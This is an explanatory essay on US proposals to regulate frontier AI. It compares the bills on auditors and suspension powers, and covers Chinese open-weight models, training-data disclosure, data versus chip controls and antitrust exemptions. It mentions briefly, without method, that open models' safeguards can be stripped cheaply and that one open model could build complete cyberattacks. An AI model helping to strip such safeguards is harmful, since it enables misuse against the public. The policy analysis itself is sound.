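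| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment |

The money is counted over three years. These tiers are almost the reverse of grandfathering, because established companies have the heaviest duties and a newcomer takes them on only as it grows.

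The July bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill 50 people. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

Three other proposals followed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. All three are aimed at developers of the most advanced models, and none is law.

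| Proposal | Who assesses models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private organisations | Commerce Department order | Overridden in July's version, kept in the revised one |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval required before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Department order | Kept |
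| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve. But most of these powers would take effect only after 18 months.

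Private assessors depend on the developers they assess for business, and a concentrated market makes this dependence worse. If an assessor has five possible clients, losing one could cost it a fifth of its business, so it has reason not to upset them. Licensing helps, because an assessor can lose its licence for being too lenient. Under SAFE AI, the evaluators would work for the government, so they would not need to win clients.

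#### Who objected

Industry and consumer groups both criticized the early federal proposals. FRONTIER grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that draft's audits could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that it would take away states' powers and said Big Tech was "celebrating" it, Gizmodo reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought overriding state laws made it worse than nothing.

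Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Maloy is the only Republican who publicly supports any of the three current bills, and she stresses that SAFE AI lets states such as Utah write their own safeguards.

Anthropic's draft drew the sharpest criticism. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to argue for blocking a model before a judge who owed no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, complained that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A developer with more customers could more easily show that blocking its model would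 do harm, so this rule would protect the largest companies most.

The draft would also have prevented the department from ever setting standards for evaluators. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

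The draft is good evidence that a leading developer tried to shape the rules in its own favour, though the company may also have feared arbitrary treatment. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". The draft is weaker evidence of regulatory capture, since the bills lawmakers published afterwards were stricter.

### Models that anyone can download

These laws would have much less effect on open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no government can recall the copies. FRONTIER's definition covers any company that has trained a frontier model and does business in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include a Chinese developer. But American officials have little power over a company with no American staff or assets.

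On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairs concluded that no American developer offered an alternative that matched the Chinese models' mix of price, performance and flexibility.

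IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Market shares based on spending, such as Menlo Ventures', therefore miss much of this use.

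Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China but doesn't make the models safer. In the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

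The chairs have a political interest in presenting Chinese technology as a threat. Their comparison with Huawei's network equipment is imperfect, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't depend on the developer for repairs or updates. Their evidence on safeguards is more worrying, and it applies equally to American open models.

Governments can still regulate the users. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs recommend banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. Such rules could constrain DoorDash but not a criminal who downloads the same model.

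Keeping the American market concentrated could even reduce regulators' leverage. If the cost of text stopped new American companies from training cheap open models, more businesses might choose Chinese ones, whose developers are largely beyond CAISI's reach.

### How copyright keeps training data secret

Data law also affects how much outsiders can learn about a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, observed that copyright disputes discourage developers from disclosing their training data, which makes outside safety research harder.

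If a model answers a difficult chemistry question, researchers need to know whether it worked out the answer or repeated one from its training data. They may also want to check whether the data contained instructions for making weapons, or descriptions of the safety tests the model later passed. Without access to the data, they can only guess from the model's answers.

A developer that publicly lists its sources also identifies people who might sue it. Listing 100,000 unlicensed books could expose it to $75 million in damages at the usual legal minimum of $750 per book, or $300 million at the rate Anthropic paid in its settlement.

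The CLEAR Act, which Schiff and the Republican senator John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require such disclosure anyway. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to send the Register of Copyrights a detailed summary of the copyrighted works it had used (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill is meant to help creators get paid, but safety researchers could also benefit if the summaries were public.

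Lawmakers could instead give safety evaluators confidential access to developers' records. FRONTIER would let its assessors see unredacted records at any time. The public reports it requires cover a model's capabilities, uses and risks, but need not describe its training data. Confidential access would work better if the law also prevented copyright owners from obtaining the records through the evaluators, because otherwise developers would have a reason to keep poor records.

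A broader bargain would protect developers from claims over old copying if they disclosed it. That might produce the most complete disclosure, but it would formally exempt early scraping that the law has so far only tolerated. Lawmakers would have to let entrants use the material incumbents copied, on the same terms, to avoid giving incumbents a lasting advantage.

### Could governments control data as they control chips?

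Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips to slow down some developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips suit this purpose because only a few companies can make them, and because officials can find large data centres, keep chips from particular buyers and count how many each buyer has.

Web text has almost none of these properties. A 15-trillion-token corpus fits on a few shelves of hard drives and is easy to copy, and the public corpora can no longer be withdrawn. FRONTIER's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations has no obvious equivalent for data, because the value of text depends on its quality and subject as well as its length.

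Restricting the collection of web data now would also burden newcomers more than the established developers that most concern regulators, because those developers already have archives. Regulators could order them to delete the archives, but the order would only work if they honestly reported every copy.

Chip controls also have gaps. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that chips had reached China through Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of any diversion. Chips wear out and become obsolete, however, so a country that loses its supply falls behind, while a smuggled corpus could be useful for many years.

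Controlling data is more promising where the dangerous material is specialised and not yet public, such as unpublished experiments on making viruses spread more easily. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a corpus. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after substantial further training on such text, and the filtering caused little loss of general ability. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a developer that wants a model with this knowledge can skip the filtering.

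The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". That wording seems broad enough to include data, but computing power would be much easier to check than data.

### When antitrust law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the existing ones. A court could treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output, and customers who proved a loss could claim three times that amount.

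A safety motive might not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court left it to Congress to decide whether an industry should be free from competition. Agreements to share test methods or warn one another of attacks are easier to defend because they don't stop anyone from selling a product. Companies may also jointly ask the government to impose a delay by law.

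The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would create an antitrust exemption. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), companies could share information about AI security risks and, if they gave written notice first, agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. Their only purpose would have to be reducing security risks, and the Attorney General could go to court to stop abuse. Supporters include Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which says that price fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

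The exemption covers deployment, so it might not protect a joint version of Anthropic's six-week delay, which applied to training. One of its main aims is to help American developers act together against foreign distillation, but this could also reduce competition at home. If their defences stopped American entrants from learning from stronger models, incumbents would have closed off a cheap substitute for early data under the protection of a safety law. The requirement for a single purpose should discourage this, but a court would find it hard to tell whether a company blocked a customer for security reasons or to hinder a competitor.

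### When more competition makes safety harder

Korinek and Vipra warn that efforts to make the AI market more competitive may conflict with safety regulation. They also warn that if AI becomes able to do any mental work a person can, a concentrated market could give the owners of the leading companies unprecedented political power. Keeping the market concentrated so that regulators have fewer companies to watch could therefore leave them with companies too powerful to control. The seriousness of the conflict between competition and safety regulation depends on which measure a government uses to help new companies enter the market.

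Public training corpora would complicate regulation the least. A government could pay for a large, well-documented collection of text that anyone may use, like the Common Pile but larger. Researchers could inspect it, and its managers could remove dangerous material for all users at once. It would help universities and small companies most, but it would probably not create many new frontier developers for regulators to supervise, because computing power would still cost too much.

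Mandatory data sharing would do more to reduce a grandfathered advantage, because incumbents would have to hand over pages that only their own crawlers saved. But sharing would also spread personal information and the work of people who have since opted out. In the race model, it could make the leader less careful if it helped an entrant become the closest rival. A government could limit these problems by sharing the archive only with developers that accept security rules and inspections. Access to data would then give the regulator some leverage over entrants, but none over incumbents, which would already have the archive.

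Open release helps competition the most and conflicts most clearly with safety regulation. It lets an entrant skip pretraining, including the search for old text, but nobody can withdraw the model if a dangerous ability is discovered later. Releasing a model no more capable than those already available adds little risk and helps entrants. But if a model can build complete cyberattacks, a regulator would need to test it before release, as MONITOR and SAFE AI propose. American rules of this kind would still not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing an equally capable model.
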